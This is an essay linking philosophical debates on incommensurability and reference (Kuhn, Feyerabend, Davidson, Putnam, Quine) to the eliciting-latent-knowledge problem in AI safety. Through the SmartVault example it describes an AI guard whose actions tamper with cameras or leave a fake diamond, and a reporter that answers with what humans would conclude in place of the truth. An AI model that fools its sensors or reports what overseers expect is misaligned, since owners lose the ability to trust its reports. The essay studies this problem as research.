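# Incommensurability between scientific theories as a model for translating a machine's beliefs into human terms

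## Two translation problems, one between theories and one between machines and people

When scientists replace a theory, they rarely keep all of its vocabulary, and since 1962 philosophers have argued about whether the older theory can be translated into the newer one. They call two theories incommensurable when no common language can state both in full. Thomas Kuhn, who made the idea famous, repeatedly denied that this prevents comparison, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*. AI safety researchers face a similar problem when they try to get a model to report, in words people already have, what it has learned about the world.

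Suppose a chemist in 1775 could ask a modern chemist whether a certain jar contains phlogiston, the substance that chemists then thought burning bodies gave off. The modern chemist could truthfully answer "no", because phlogiston does not exist, but the same answer would be true of every other jar, so it would not tell the questioner anything specific to this one. Now suppose an owner asks an AI guard whether the diamond is still in the vault. Diamonds, unlike phlogiston, exist, but the AI may have predicted everything the cameras will show without using the concept of a diamond. Somebody then has to work out which part of its calculations bears on the question.

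### The vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep powerful AI systems in line with what people want. The building is full of sensors and actuators that can stop a thief. The owner can watch the room through a camera, but the useful combinations of actuators are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system is built around a predictor, a model that takes in the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the system uses that model to search for actions whose predicted footage people would judge good.

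This can go wrong even when every part works as designed. Some sequences of actions end with a fake on the pedestal, or with a camera that shows a diamond whatever is in the room, and their predicted footage looks as good as footage of a safe diamond. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues would rather not depend on that, since the owner would then be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. They start from the observation that a predictor that correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show must somehow have taken the tampering into account. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a model to report such facts, which it uses to make predictions but which the footage does not reveal.

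Their first attempt adds a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on easy cases, where people know the answers. In these cases a weak AI runs the vault, so any tampering is clumsy enough for people to spot. People label what happened, and training pushes the reporter to agree with the labels. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI runs the vault and people can no longer tell what happened.

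At least two very different reporters would pass this training. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities for their values. The human's network has a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's network might have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. A direct translator loops over the points, finds the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted footage, and gives that as its answer without using the points.

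Write $z$ for the predictor's internal state, $a$ for the actions and $v$ for the predicted footage. To a question $q$ the direct translator gives an answer $T(q,z)$, and the human simulator gives $H(q,a,v)$. Training scores a reporter by its loss, a measure of how far its answers depart from the human labels. In every training case people could see what had happened, so

$$T(q,z) = H(q,a,v) = \text{the human label},$$

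and the two reporters get the same loss. They disagree only where the footage would fool people, and those are the cases that nobody could label. If the labellers make mistakes, matters are worse, because the human simulator copies the mistakes and scores better than the direct translator.

Better data helps, but only against some simulators. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the result, knowing what the trick did. On those labels, a direct translator would do better than a simulator of an ordinary observer, but no better than a simulator of a much more careful observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That second simulator would still miss an attack that relied on physics no person understands.

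In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved more generally that no feedback-based training strategy that looks only at behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. This holds even if all the feedback is correct, because an agent that simulates the evaluation can do just as well in training. The theorem leaves open whether such training often produces an honest agent, and it does not rule out methods that examine a model's internals. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the two imagined reporters to motivate a method that trains a language model under many grades of oversight, in the hope of drawing out, at deployment, what the model has learned about an ideal evaluator.

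### Ontology mismatch

In the formal setting of Friedl and colleagues, every question refers to a variable by its unique name, so the asker and answerer always agree on which variables there are, but in the vault they might not. An ontology is the set of kinds of things, properties and relations that a theory, a person or a model uses to represent the world. An ontology mismatch occurs when a model predicts well with an ontology that lacks or redefines the concepts people use.

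Christiano and colleagues arrive at this case by asking what would happen if people reasoned with whichever network predicts the footage best. Ideally, they would learn something new, perhaps about transistors, and keep their concepts of "diamond" and "robber". In the worst case, the network has no variable for either, and people could predict the footage very well without knowing how to label the diamond safe or stolen.

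Their main example of a mismatch is a deep change in physical theory. People might think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while an AI thinks in terms of atoms and the void, or people might use the standard model of particle physics while the AI uses vibrating strings. They find this picture useful, though they doubt that real mismatches will look like it. A question can still have the same answer despite such a mismatch. For example, an AI that represents the world as constantly changing fields may have no single variable for a lasting chair. When somebody asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago, the AI should still say yes if the chair has just been standing there. If somebody has swapped it for a lookalike, the answer "it's the same chair, nothing has happened to it" is wrong.

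The gap between the predictor's ontology and the human's does change how much work translation takes. If the predictor represents the world as rigid bodies, a fairly short rule might turn its variables into a count of the people in a room. If its basic objects are molecules instead, the rule may be longer, and longer again for atoms and then fields. The human simulator's task stays the same because it depends on the human's network, which hasn't changed. A training method that favours simple reporters in order to get the direct translator may therefore favour the simulator once the predictor's ontology is remote enough. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's post announcing the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

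### Sense, reference and extension

Philosophers of language distinguish a term's sense from its reference, a distinction that goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege. As Sankey (2000) explains in *The language of science*, the sense of a term is the concept or definition that a speaker grasps in understanding it, and its reference is the object or objects it names. "The Evening Star" and "the Morning Star" differ in sense, and astronomers had to discover that both refer to Venus.

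For a word that applies to many things, such as "rabbit", the useful notion is its extension, which Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, defines as the set of things the word is true of. Two terms can have the same extension and still differ in sense. For example, if every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to the same animals. Putnam adds that treating an extension as a set is a severe idealisation, because words like "tree" lack the sharp boundary that a set has.

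Reference matters more than sense when comparing theories, a point Sankey credits to the philosopher Israel Scheffler. If one person says the Evening Star is a star and another says the Morning Star is a planet, they cannot both be right, even if neither knows they are talking about the same object. Rival theories can contradict each other in the same way when their terms differ in sense, provided the terms refer to the same things. Whether two terms refer to the same thing depends on how terms get their reference.

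### Descriptions and samples

*Reference* (Devitt, 1998) sets out the two basic accounts of how terms refer. According to the description theory, speakers associate a description with a term, and the term refers to whatever satisfies that description. They might associate "Aristotle" with "the last great philosopher of antiquity", and "tiger" with something like "large, striped, meat-eating cat". A looser version ties the term to a cluster of descriptions and requires only that the referent satisfy most of them.

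According to the historical-causal theory, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed around 1970, a word like "gold" gets its reference when somebody applies it to samples. From then on, it refers to everything with the same internal structure as those samples. Later speakers borrow the reference from earlier ones, along a chain that leads back to the original naming. They don't have to be able to describe the substance correctly, and many people who talk about gold could not tell it from fool's gold.

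Putnam argued for this with a thought experiment. Twin Earth is like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes, which looks and tastes like water, is a different compound, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and an Earth speaker and a Twin Earth counterpart could have had the same beliefs about the liquid each called "water". Yet Putnam holds that the Earth word applied to H2O in 1750, just as it did in 1950, and the Twin Earth word applied to XYZ. If he is right, speakers' beliefs do not determine what their words apply to.

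Putnam treats gold in the same way. If a piece of metal passes every test Archimedes had but fails the modern ones, then on Putnam's view the Greek word for gold never applied to it, and Archimedes would have been wrong to call it gold. Putnam thinks Archimedes would eventually have agreed, since further experiments could have shown him that the metal behaved differently from the other pieces he called gold, perhaps by separating into two metals when melted. A person who doubts that later theories give better descriptions of the same things has no reason to let modern chemistry decide what a Greek word applied to. Putnam accepts this, and replies that such a person should give up the notion of extension.

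If a description from a theory fixes a term's reference, scientists who later reject the description must conclude that the term referred to something else or to nothing. If a link to samples fixes the reference instead, they can change nearly all their beliefs about the samples and still be talking about the same stuff.

Devitt considers a version of the description theory on which each term in a theory gets its reference from its connections with all the others. On this view, an error anywhere in the theory means that none of its terms refers. Scientists will probably replace their present theories too, so the terms in those theories probably don't refer either.

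The causal account also has difficulties. A Siberian tiger is also a tiger, a feline and a mammal, so pointing at one does not settle which of these kinds a new word names. Philosophers call this the qua problem. Raatikainen (2007), in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science*, observes that defenders of the account have long answered it by letting whoever introduces a word also use a description, and that they never claimed that the account covers every word. "Jack the Ripper" refers, if it refers at all, to whoever committed most of a certain series of murders. A name for a substance that nobody has isolated may work in the same way. Samples can also turn out to have no single structure in common. Putnam notes that people apply the word "jade" to two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite.

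A direct translator would answer some questions differently under these accounts. Suppose a thief leaves a fake that passes every test the owner knows, and the owner asks whether the stone on the pedestal is a diamond. The answer is yes if passing those tests is all it takes to be a diamond, but no if the word applies to whatever shares a structure with the stones that people first called diamonds, just as the answer was no for Archimedes' metal. Christiano and colleagues treat a convincing fake as a clear case of the diamond being gone, so they need a reporter that can apply the owner's word correctly where the owner could not.

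### Kinds of conceptual change

Different things have happened to scientific terms when theories changed. Chemists dropped "phlogiston". Physicists dropped "caloric", the supposed fluid of heat, and "ether", the supposed medium for light, but kept some of the equations they had reached with the help of each. They kept the word "mass" from Newton to Einstein, but philosophers still dispute whether it refers to the same thing in both theories. Biologists now use several concepts of "species" that do not always group organisms the same way. Later investigators distinguished heat from temperature, where earlier ones had a single concept that matched neither. Quantum mechanics presents a different difficulty, because physicists agree on how to get predictions from it but disagree about what it describes.

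## What Kuhn and Feyerabend meant by incommensurability

Two lengths are incommensurable when they have no common measure, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Euclid's *Elements*. The side and the diagonal of a square are the usual example. Suppose some small unit fitted exactly $n$ times into the side and $m$ times into the diagonal, and take the largest such unit, so that $m$ and $n$ have no common factor. By Pythagoras' theorem

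$$m^2 = 2n^2,$$

so $m$ is even. Writing $m = 2k$ gives $n^2 = 2k^2$, so $n$ is even as well, and the two numbers share a factor of 2 after all. No such unit exists, however small. Anyone can still compare the lengths, though: the diagonal is longer, by a factor of about 1.414.

In 1962 Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend both borrowed the word "incommensurable" to describe pairs of scientific theories. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), Kuhn wrote that he had used the word more broadly than Feyerabend, but that Feyerabend had made more sweeping claims. Both held that the meanings of terms like "force" and "element" often change with the theory, and that when they do, nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. Many readers took this to mean that nobody can compare the theories either. Shapere's *Incommensurability* (1998)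 describes them as holding that Newton's and Einstein's concepts of mass are "too radically different to be compared at all". Both men rejected that reading, though it is easy to see how people got it from Feyerabend.

### Feyerabend's argument

In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), Feyerabend attacked a standard account of how a new theory explains the one it replaces. On this account, which he found in the philosophers Ernest Nagel and Carl Hempel, scientists deduce the old laws from the new theory, and the words keep their meanings throughout. Feyerabend thought both claims were wrong about the large changes in physics.

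Sometimes the trouble is only numerical. In Galileo's physics, a body falling near the ground has a constant acceleration. In Newton's, the acceleration $g$ weakens with the height $h$ above an earth of radius $R$:

$$g(h) = \frac{g(0)}{(1+h/R)^2} \approx g(0)\left(1-\frac{2h}{R}\right).$$

Newton's theory implies a slightly different law from Galileo's. The difference is about three parts in 100,000 over a drop of 100 metres, far too small for Galileo to have noticed. This is an ordinary contradiction, and anyone with good enough instruments can settle it.

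Feyerabend's example of incommensurability comes from medieval physics. Aristotle had held that whatever moves needs something to keep it moving, which made it hard to explain why a stone keeps flying after it leaves the hand. Some later thinkers proposed that the hand gives the stone an inner force, its impetus, which air and gravity gradually use up. Without outside forces, the impetus would stay constant and the stone would keep moving in a straight line at constant speed. Newton's first law predicts the same motion, so impetus might seem to be part of Newton's physics under another name.

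Feyerabend considers several ways to express impetus in Newtonian terms. Momentum, which is mass times velocity, has the right numerical value, but impetus is supposed to push the stone along, and momentum is a result of the stone's motion. A Newtonian can define a force that keeps the stone moving, but by the second law, $F = ma$, this force is zero because the stone is not accelerating. Somebody could instead keep both terms and add the hypothesis that momentum is always accompanied by an equal amount of impetus. A Newtonian has to reject that too, because it implies that a force sustains the stone's motion, and in Newtonian mechanics that motion needs no force.

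The general argument starts from the claim that a term gets its meaning from the principles of its theory. The meaning of "impetus", for example, depends on the principle that every motion has a mover. The principles of the newer theory conflict with those of the old one, so nobody can accept the newer theory and keep using the old terms in their old sense. It follows that nobody can deduce a statement of the old theory from the new one. Statements from the two theories also cannot contradict each other, because they would have to use their words in the same sense to do so. Feyerabend concludes that "incommensurable theories may not possess any comparable consequences, observational or otherwise".

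Feyerabend argues that the meaning of even a simple observation report depends on the observer's theory. He compares a human observer to a voltmeter. Someone who knew only how the pointer moves and what happens inside the case could not work out that it indicates voltage, because that takes a theory. Likewise, the sight of a ball may cause both an Aristotelian and a Newtonian to say "the ball fell down", but they mean different things by it. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia gives it, the Aristotelian means that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place, and the Newtonian means that gravity pulled it towards the centre of the earth.

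This seems to include too much in the sentence's meaning. The two could bet on where the ball will land and agree on who won. By Scheffler's point about reference, they can contradict each other as long as they are talking about the same ball and the same ground. Sankey (2006), in *Incommensurability*, replies on Feyerabend's and Kuhn's behalf that reference, too, sometimes changes between theories. Scheffler's point doesn't help in those cases, which include Kuhn's later examples.

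### Testing rivals that cannot contradict each other

Feyerabend thought that experiments could decide between two theories even when no prediction of one contradicts any prediction of the other. His example was Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles suspended in a fluid. The second law of classical thermodynamics rules out a machine that keeps running just by drawing heat from surroundings at a single temperature. A Brownian particle does this, since the heat of the fluid keeps it moving against the fluid's resistance.

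Yet physicists could not have discovered this by checking thermodynamics directly. They would have had to trace the particle's exact path to find its energy and measure the tiny amounts of heat lost by the surrounding fluid, and no instrument could do either. The refutation came through a rival, the kinetic theory, in which heat is the motion of molecules. Einstein used it to calculate the statistics of the particles' movements, and Jean Perrin's experiments confirmed his results. Feyerabend concluded that scientists should want several incompatible theories at once, because some of the facts that count against an accepted theory can be discovered only with the help of another.

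Feyerabend still had to explain how a theory can predict well if its rivals do not share a description of what it predicts. He imagined a robot with no sense organs that has the theory and the starting conditions built in. The theory predicts well if the robot's reactions to its surroundings exactly match those of people who have learned to get around there without the theory. Only the behaviour has to match, whatever the robot or the people mean by what they say. He conceded that this standard is partly subjective, since people's theories also affect how they behave. The SmartVault's predictor passes a similar test whenever it forecasts the footage correctly.

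### Kuhn's claim of 1962 and how it narrowed

Kuhn came to the idea by reading Aristotle. As a graduate student in the 1940s, he kept finding passages on physics that seemed wrong to the point of absurdity, but he could not believe Aristotle would write nonsense. The passages made sense once he saw that Aristotle's word for "motion" covers any change from one condition to another, including growth and decay, and not just a change of place.

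In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn wrote that scientists work for long periods within a paradigm, a shared framework of theory, methods and model solutions, and occasionally exchange it for another. He called successive paradigms incommensurable for several reasons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains. Their supporters disagree about which problems matter. Many of Newton's early readers rejected his theory because it did not explain why bodies attract each other, which followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected any mechanics to do. Once physicists accepted the theory, they stopped treating this as a scientific question until general relativity revived it. The two sides also use many of the same words with different meanings. They even see different things, in a sense that Kuhn admitted he could not explain further. Where an Aristotelian saw a body falling under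 constraint, a Newtonian sees a pendulum. Kuhn called communication between the two sides "inevitably partial", a phrase Kitcher quotes in *Implications of Incommensurability* (1983).

One kind of incommensurability, which philosophers now call methodological, arises when scientists lack a common standard for choosing between theories. Kuhn thought that scientists judge theories by their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but that no rule fixes how much each should count. Two reasonable scientists can therefore weigh these criteria differently and prefer different theories, even if they agree on the meaning of every word. Asking a machine what it believes raises a different problem, one about meaning, which would remain even if everybody agreed on how to choose theories.

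Over the following decades Kuhn gave up most of the 1962 claim and kept the part about meaning. By 1983 he described incommensurability as local, in that most words keep their meanings through a revolution and only small groups of terms, defined through one another, resist translation. In *Dubbing and Redubbing* (1990) he called his earlier talk of non-linguistic incommensurability an overextension, because he had come to think that scientists pick up much of what had seemed non-linguistic, such as the use of an instrument, while learning the language.

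On the local version, incommensurable theories can share many predictions. An astronomer who puts the earth at the centre and one who puts the sun there can both forecast where Mars will appear tonight and check by looking. Sankey, in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (1993), finds little in common between Kuhn's late account and the original, while Kuhn thought he had only made his first insight more specific. Sankey seems right about standards and perception, which the late account leaves out. But Kuhn had already claimed in 1962 that whole groups of terms shift together.

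### Planets and the no-overlap principle

In its last form the idea concerns kind terms, words such as "dog", "gold" and "planet" that sort things into kinds. A community's structured vocabulary of such terms is what Kuhn calls its lexicon. Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, lays down a no-overlap principle for them: two kind terms of one lexicon may share members only if one kind contains the other. For terms with extensions $A$ and $B$, this means that

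$$A \cap B = \varnothing, \quad A \subseteq B \quad \text{or} \quad B \subseteq A.$$

"Dog" and "mammal" can share members because every dog is a mammal, but no dog is also a cat, and no gold ring is also a silver ring. The duck-billed platypus, which lays eggs and suckles its young, therefore did not fit the existing classification. Zoologists had to redraw part of it rather than just add another label. They ended up calling the platypus a mammal, but doing so somewhat changed what "mammal" meant.

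Kuhn defends the no-overlap principle on the grounds that people learn kind terms together with expectations about how things of that kind behave. If something belonged to two kinds that only partly overlap, people would have two sets of laws for it, and the laws might disagree. The principle is too strong for nouns in general. Kuhn counts almost any noun that can take "a" or "an" as a kind term, but "dog" and "pet" partly overlap, since some dogs are pets, some dogs are not, and some pets are cats. The principle is more plausible for kinds that appear in scientific laws, such as planets.

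For Ptolemy, in the second century, the planets were the bodies that wander against the fixed stars as they circle the earth. Copernicus put the sun at the centre in 1543, and the membership changed:

| | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | planets | planets |
| Sun, Moon | planets | not planets |
| Earth | not a planet | planet |

The two kinds share five members, and neither contains the other. Suppose a Ptolemaic astronomer wants to state the Copernican claim "planets orbit the sun". With the old sense of "planet", the claim would mean that the sun orbits itself, and it would leave out the earth. The astronomer might keep the old word and add a new one, "planet-C", for Copernicus's kind. But then Mars is both a planet and a planet-C, which breaks the no-overlap principle. The astronomer would have to expect Mars to circle a motionless earth because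 it is a planet, and to circle the sun along with a moving earth because it is a planet-C. So anyone who describes the sky with the new word has to stop describing it with the old one.

We could avoid the kind term and say that Mercury, Venus, the earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn orbit the sun. A Ptolemaic astronomer could understand that sentence and deny it, but it covers only the known planets, not one that nobody had discovered yet, such as Uranus at the time. Kuhn discusses a similar case, the English sentence "the cat sat on the mat". French has several words for floor coverings, such as *tapis* and *paillasson*, but none of them matches "mat". A French speaker can always find a sentence that describes a particular cat on a particular mat, but no single French sentence is true in all and only the situations where the English one is. A case-by-case translation might still be good enough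 for the SmartVault's owner, who is asking about one diamond on one occasion.

Feyerabend reserved incommensurability for theories general enough to affect how people describe everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he did not accept the planets as an example, because a theory of the planets is too narrow.

Kuhn also uses changes of classification against Putnam's claim that "water" applied to H2O in 1750 just as it does now. Kuhn points out that ice and steam are H2O too, but chemists in 1750 still distinguished substances largely by whether they were solid, liquid or gaseous, and they took water to be essentially liquid. They didn't redraw their categories to let one substance exist in all three states until the 1780s. A modern chemist can still pick out what the earlier ones called water by describing it as H2O in liquid form. But that description uses two properties, whereas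 Putnam relied on a single hidden essence, and Kuhn asks why two should be enough. He allows that Putnam's account very nearly works for "gold", because gold is widespread and easily recognised, and people have applied the word to much the same samples throughout history. "Diamond" is probably more like "gold" than like "planet", which would make the vault one of the easier cases.

### How students learn "force", "mass" and "weight"

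In the planet example, a single term came to cover different objects. To explain why terms change in groups, Kuhn looks at how students learn the terms of Newtonian physics. A student begins with words for objects, places and times, and with enough mathematics to describe velocity and acceleration. Teachers then introduce "force", "mass" and "weight" by showing examples and stating laws that contain the words, rather than by defining them one at a time. The student learns what the words mean and how the world behaves in the same lessons.

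The examples for "force" include a straining muscle, a stretched spring and a heavy body. The student also has to unlearn the common idea that a thrown stone moves under a force while a falling stone or a spinning top moves by itself. For a Newtonian, forces are at work in all three. Only motion in a straight line at constant speed is free of force. This is hard to show on earth, and Kuhn remembered a lecturer who tried by sliding a block of ice across a sheet of glass. Most students learn the idea from a statement of Newton's first law. They then learn to measure forces with a spring balance, which requires Hooke's law, that a spring's stretch is proportional to the force, and Newton's third law, that the weight pulls on the spring as hard as the spring pulls on the weight.

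From here there are different routes. On the usual one, the teacher presents the second law, $F = ma$, as a fact about moving bodies, although the student does not yet fully know what $m$ is. The student uses the law to find out, by applying a known force and measuring the acceleration:

$$m = \frac{F}{a}.$$

With masses in hand, the student can learn from observation that two bodies a distance $r$ apart attract each other with a force

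$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant, and that a body's weight is an attraction of this sort. A body therefore weighs less on the Moon than on the earth, although its mass is the same. A spring balance registers the difference. A pan balance does not, because it compares masses.

On another route the teacher starts with the law of gravitation, and the student measures a body's mass by the strength of its attraction. Weight follows immediately, and the student then discovers by experiment that $F = ma$. People who have taken different routes apply the words to the same things and accept the same laws. They differ only over which law is a discovery and which is part of the meaning of "mass", and this never comes up in ordinary work. Kuhn compares them to people who locate Chicago on maps with different coordinates.

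Suppose that the Moon's orbit departs from what Newton's theory predicts. Physicists who learned "mass" from the second law can consider changing the law of gravitation, but they cannot give up the second law without losing the meaning they learned for the word. Those who learned it from the law of gravitation can consider changing the second law, but not the law of gravitation. If neither change works, physicists have to alter both laws together, and they cannot describe a world in which both are false while "force" and "mass" keep their Newtonian meanings. They have to use the words in new ways until new meanings become established, as Kuhn thinks they did on the way to Einstein's physics.

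Kuhn admits that he has simplified how students learn. Real students learn by several routes mixed together, so physicists can give up one law or example while the others hold the meanings steady. Kuhn thinks there is no definite answer to how many they could give up before meanings change, just as there is none to whether one could play chess without the queen. That may well be right, but it makes his account hard to use for predicting where translation will fail, since nobody can say in advance when a change of belief becomes a change of meaning. He adds that a person who was born with the same lexicon, or got it from a neurosurgeon, would be limited in the same ways as someone who was taught it. If so, a neural network that gets its concepts from training could be as well.

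### Translating a lexicon and learning one

Kuhn uses "translation" in a narrower sense than professional translators do. He means a manual that gives, for every sentence of one language in its context, a sentence of the other that is true in the same circumstances. Professional translators compromise, keeping one aspect of a sentence at the expense of another. When Kuhn equates incommensurability with untranslatability, he means that some sentences of the older theory have no equivalent that such a manual could give.

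He thought that those sentences could still be understood. A historian can learn Aristotle's "motion" or Ptolemy's "planet" much as an anthropologist learns a language, by working out how people used the words. Kuhn says this produces "bilinguals, not translators". Any two lexicons agree in most places, and without that agreement the historian would have nowhere to start. The historian can even add the old terms to modern English to explain them to readers, which is partly why the philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that anything here was untranslatable. But Kuhn thought the borrowed terms had to stay separate from the modern ones. A bilingual must always remember which lexicon is in use, because the same words can make a different statement in each.

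A direct translator is closer to Kuhn's translation manual than to his historian, because it has to answer in the owner's words. If some of the predictor's kinds cut across the owner's, as Copernicus's planets cut across Ptolemy's, no manual would cover everything the predictor represents. The owner might still learn the predictor's concepts, but with less help than Kuhn had in learning Aristotle's, since Aristotle wrote for readers and the predictor's representations were not made to be read.

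## The objection that an untranslatable theory makes no sense

Ten years before Kuhn distinguished learning an old theory's language from translating it, the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody could have grounds for calling something a language if they could not translate any of it. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) attacks the idea that people with different systems of concepts divide up one world in ways that do not translate into each other. He treats people as sharing a system of concepts if their languages translate into each other, then asks whether translation could fail completely and whether it could fail in part.

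### Davidson's argument against total failure

Davidson could have won by definition, by refusing to call anything a language unless English speakers can translate it. He thinks this is true but wants to reach it as a conclusion. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A creature that speaks a language must have many precise beliefs and intentions.
2. An interpreter can credit a creature with beliefs that precise only by interpreting its words.
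3. Which sentences a speaker accepts depends both on what the sentences mean and on what the speaker believes. An interpreter who knows neither has to start by assuming that most of what the speaker believes is true, as far as the interpreter can judge.
4. On that assumption, the interpreter matches sentences that the speaker accepts with sentences that the interpreter accepts. A successful match is a translation.
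5. So evidence that the creature speaks a language is also evidence that the interpreter can translate it, and nobody could have evidence of a wholly untranslatable language.

The principle of charity is the assumption that a speaker is mostly right. Davidson's example is a friend who watches a ketch sail past and says "Look at that handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ in where the smaller one stands. If the friend has good eyes and a clear view, the friend is more likely to be using "yawl" for what other people call a ketch than to have mistaken one boat for the other. Davidson thinks that all interpretation works like this, and that an interpreter who refused to assume wide agreement could not begin.

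One might object that small differences between languages can add up. Perhaps English speakers can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but Plutonian is too remote for English speakers to translate. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly. This shows that we could not be sure Plutonian was a language. It would show that Plutonian isn't a language only if we must be able to find out that any language is one.

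Davidson has another argument, aimed at people who would count something as a system of concepts if it fits or predicts experience, whether or not anybody can translate it. The SmartVault's predictor seems to qualify. Davidson replies that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so the proposal amounts to a theory that is "largely true but not translatable". He doubts that anybody understands truth in a foreign language apart from translation. Here he relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield a statement like this for every sentence:

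"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The words after "if and only if" translate the German. For an untranslatable sentence, there would be nothing to put there.

This argument has less force against a predictor, which forecasts footage and need not produce sentences. People can check its forecasts without translating anything. Fitting the camera's evidence is also different from being right about the diamond, since a good predictor also forecasts what a tampered camera will show. In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski (2022) objects to treating accurate prediction as a theory of truth because it leaves out the truth about anything beyond the observations. Davidson could answer that something without a language has no beliefs to translate. "Belief" may then be the wrong word, but the predictor still uses something to forecast the effects of tampering, and the owner still wants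 to know about it.

### Describing an old theory in modern English

Davidson also accuses Kuhn of refuting himself. He writes that Kuhn brilliantly describes how things were before a scientific revolution, but of course does so in the language we have after it. Putnam made the same complaint in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), where he found it incoherent to call Galileo's notions incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length. He added that if we could not translate past scientists, we would have no reason to regard them as thinkers.

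Melogno (2020) presents Kuhn's distinction between interpretation and translation as a response to both critics. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn holds that historians can and must interpret an old theory in a later language, but that this is different from translating it. A historian can use modern English to teach readers how earlier scientists used certain words, even if no English words could replace them, and then keep those words when stating the theory.

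Kuhn gives an example from the physicist Max Planck, whose early papers refer to an "energy element" $h\nu$, where $h$ is a constant and $\nu$ a frequency. Modern readers take this to be a quantum, an indivisible packet of energy. Kuhn says that before 1907 Planck meant only a mental division of a continuous range of energies, and that a physical system could have any energy in the range. Planck's passages stop looking absurd once a reader knows this. But translation may not have failed here, since a translator could write "mental division of the range of energies" wherever Planck wrote "energy element". Kuhn would answer that such terms change meaning in groups, and that a phrase that replaces one will not preserve its connections with the others.

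He compares the translator of a scientific text to a translator of literature, who has to compromise. This departed from the view held before the 1960s, when people supposed that scientific texts required no such compromise (Kindi, 2019, *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation*).

Kuhn's reply answers the charge of self-contradiction. People teach each other words without having synonyms for them, so the critics need a further argument to show that a person can translate whatever they can learn. But the reply leaves open whether the old words become part of English once readers have learned them. If they do, English can state the old theory.

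Sankey, in *Translation Failure Between Theories* (1991), avoids this difficulty by comparing only the special vocabularies of two theories, which may both be part of English. A term from one theory is untranslatable into the other if no term there could have its reference fixed in the same ways. For example, if part of what fixes the reference of "impetus" is the description "the force that keeps a moving stone moving", a Newtonian cannot introduce a term in that way, because there is no such force in Newton's theory. English as a whole can still describe what medieval physicists believed. This meets Davidson's objection, as Sankey thinks it does, but the resulting claim is much weaker than Kuhn's early talk of scientists living in different worlds. On Sankey's version, a reporter that cannot express something in the owner's present vocabulary might still be able to express it in an enlarged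 one.

### Total failure and local failure

Davidson's argument works best against the claim that translation fails completely, which Kuhn no longer made by 1983. Davidson accepts that one language may have a word for a set of things that another language has no word for, as long as most of the translation succeeds and the two languages pick out the same objects. Kuhn's example of the planets fits that description. Ptolemy and Copernicus could both point to Mars, the sun and the earth, but they disagreed about which of them to group together as planets.

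The vault case may be harder, because the predictor might have a variable for every point in space but none for a diamond. The predictor and its owner would then not start with the same objects, and the owner would first have to work out which collections of points count as one object.

Davidson has a further objection that does apply to partial failure. When two people accept different sentences, he thinks no general principle or evidence can force us to say that they differ in their concepts rather than in their beliefs. Kuhn comes close to admitting this when he says there is no definite number of laws physicists could give up before the meaning of "mass" changes. Davidson seems right that the line is vague, but it may still matter which side a case falls on. Suppose a reporter says that the diamond is safe when a thief has replaced it with a fake. If the predictor failed to foresee the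 theft, the owner needs a better predictor, but if the reporter applies "diamond" to the fake, the owner needs a better reporter. Someone who can examine the predictor might be able to tell which problem it is, whereas Davidson's interpreter has only the sentences a speaker accepts.

### Quine and the problem of too many translations

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine had the opposite worry, that more than one translation would fit. In *Word and Object* (1960) he imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, somebody says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at one of these points at all of them. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that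 one, but would first have to translate "is the same as". A linguist who took that phrase to mean "belongs to the same animal as" could still translate "gavagai" as "attached part of a rabbit".

Quine also made a stronger claim, the indeterminacy of translation. He held that two translation manuals could fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still disagree about how to translate whole sentences, because a difference in one translation can make up for a difference in another. If so, there is no fact about which manual is correct.

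Sankey describes a middle stage, between Kuhn's early and late accounts, in which Kuhn likened incommensurability to Quine's indeterminacy of translation. By 1990 Kuhn thought that most or all of Quine's arguments could equally support the opposite conclusion, that instead of infinitely many translations there are "often none at all". Kuhn thought we must give up either the traditional notion of meaning, as Quine did, or the assumption that any language can express whatever another can, as he did himself.

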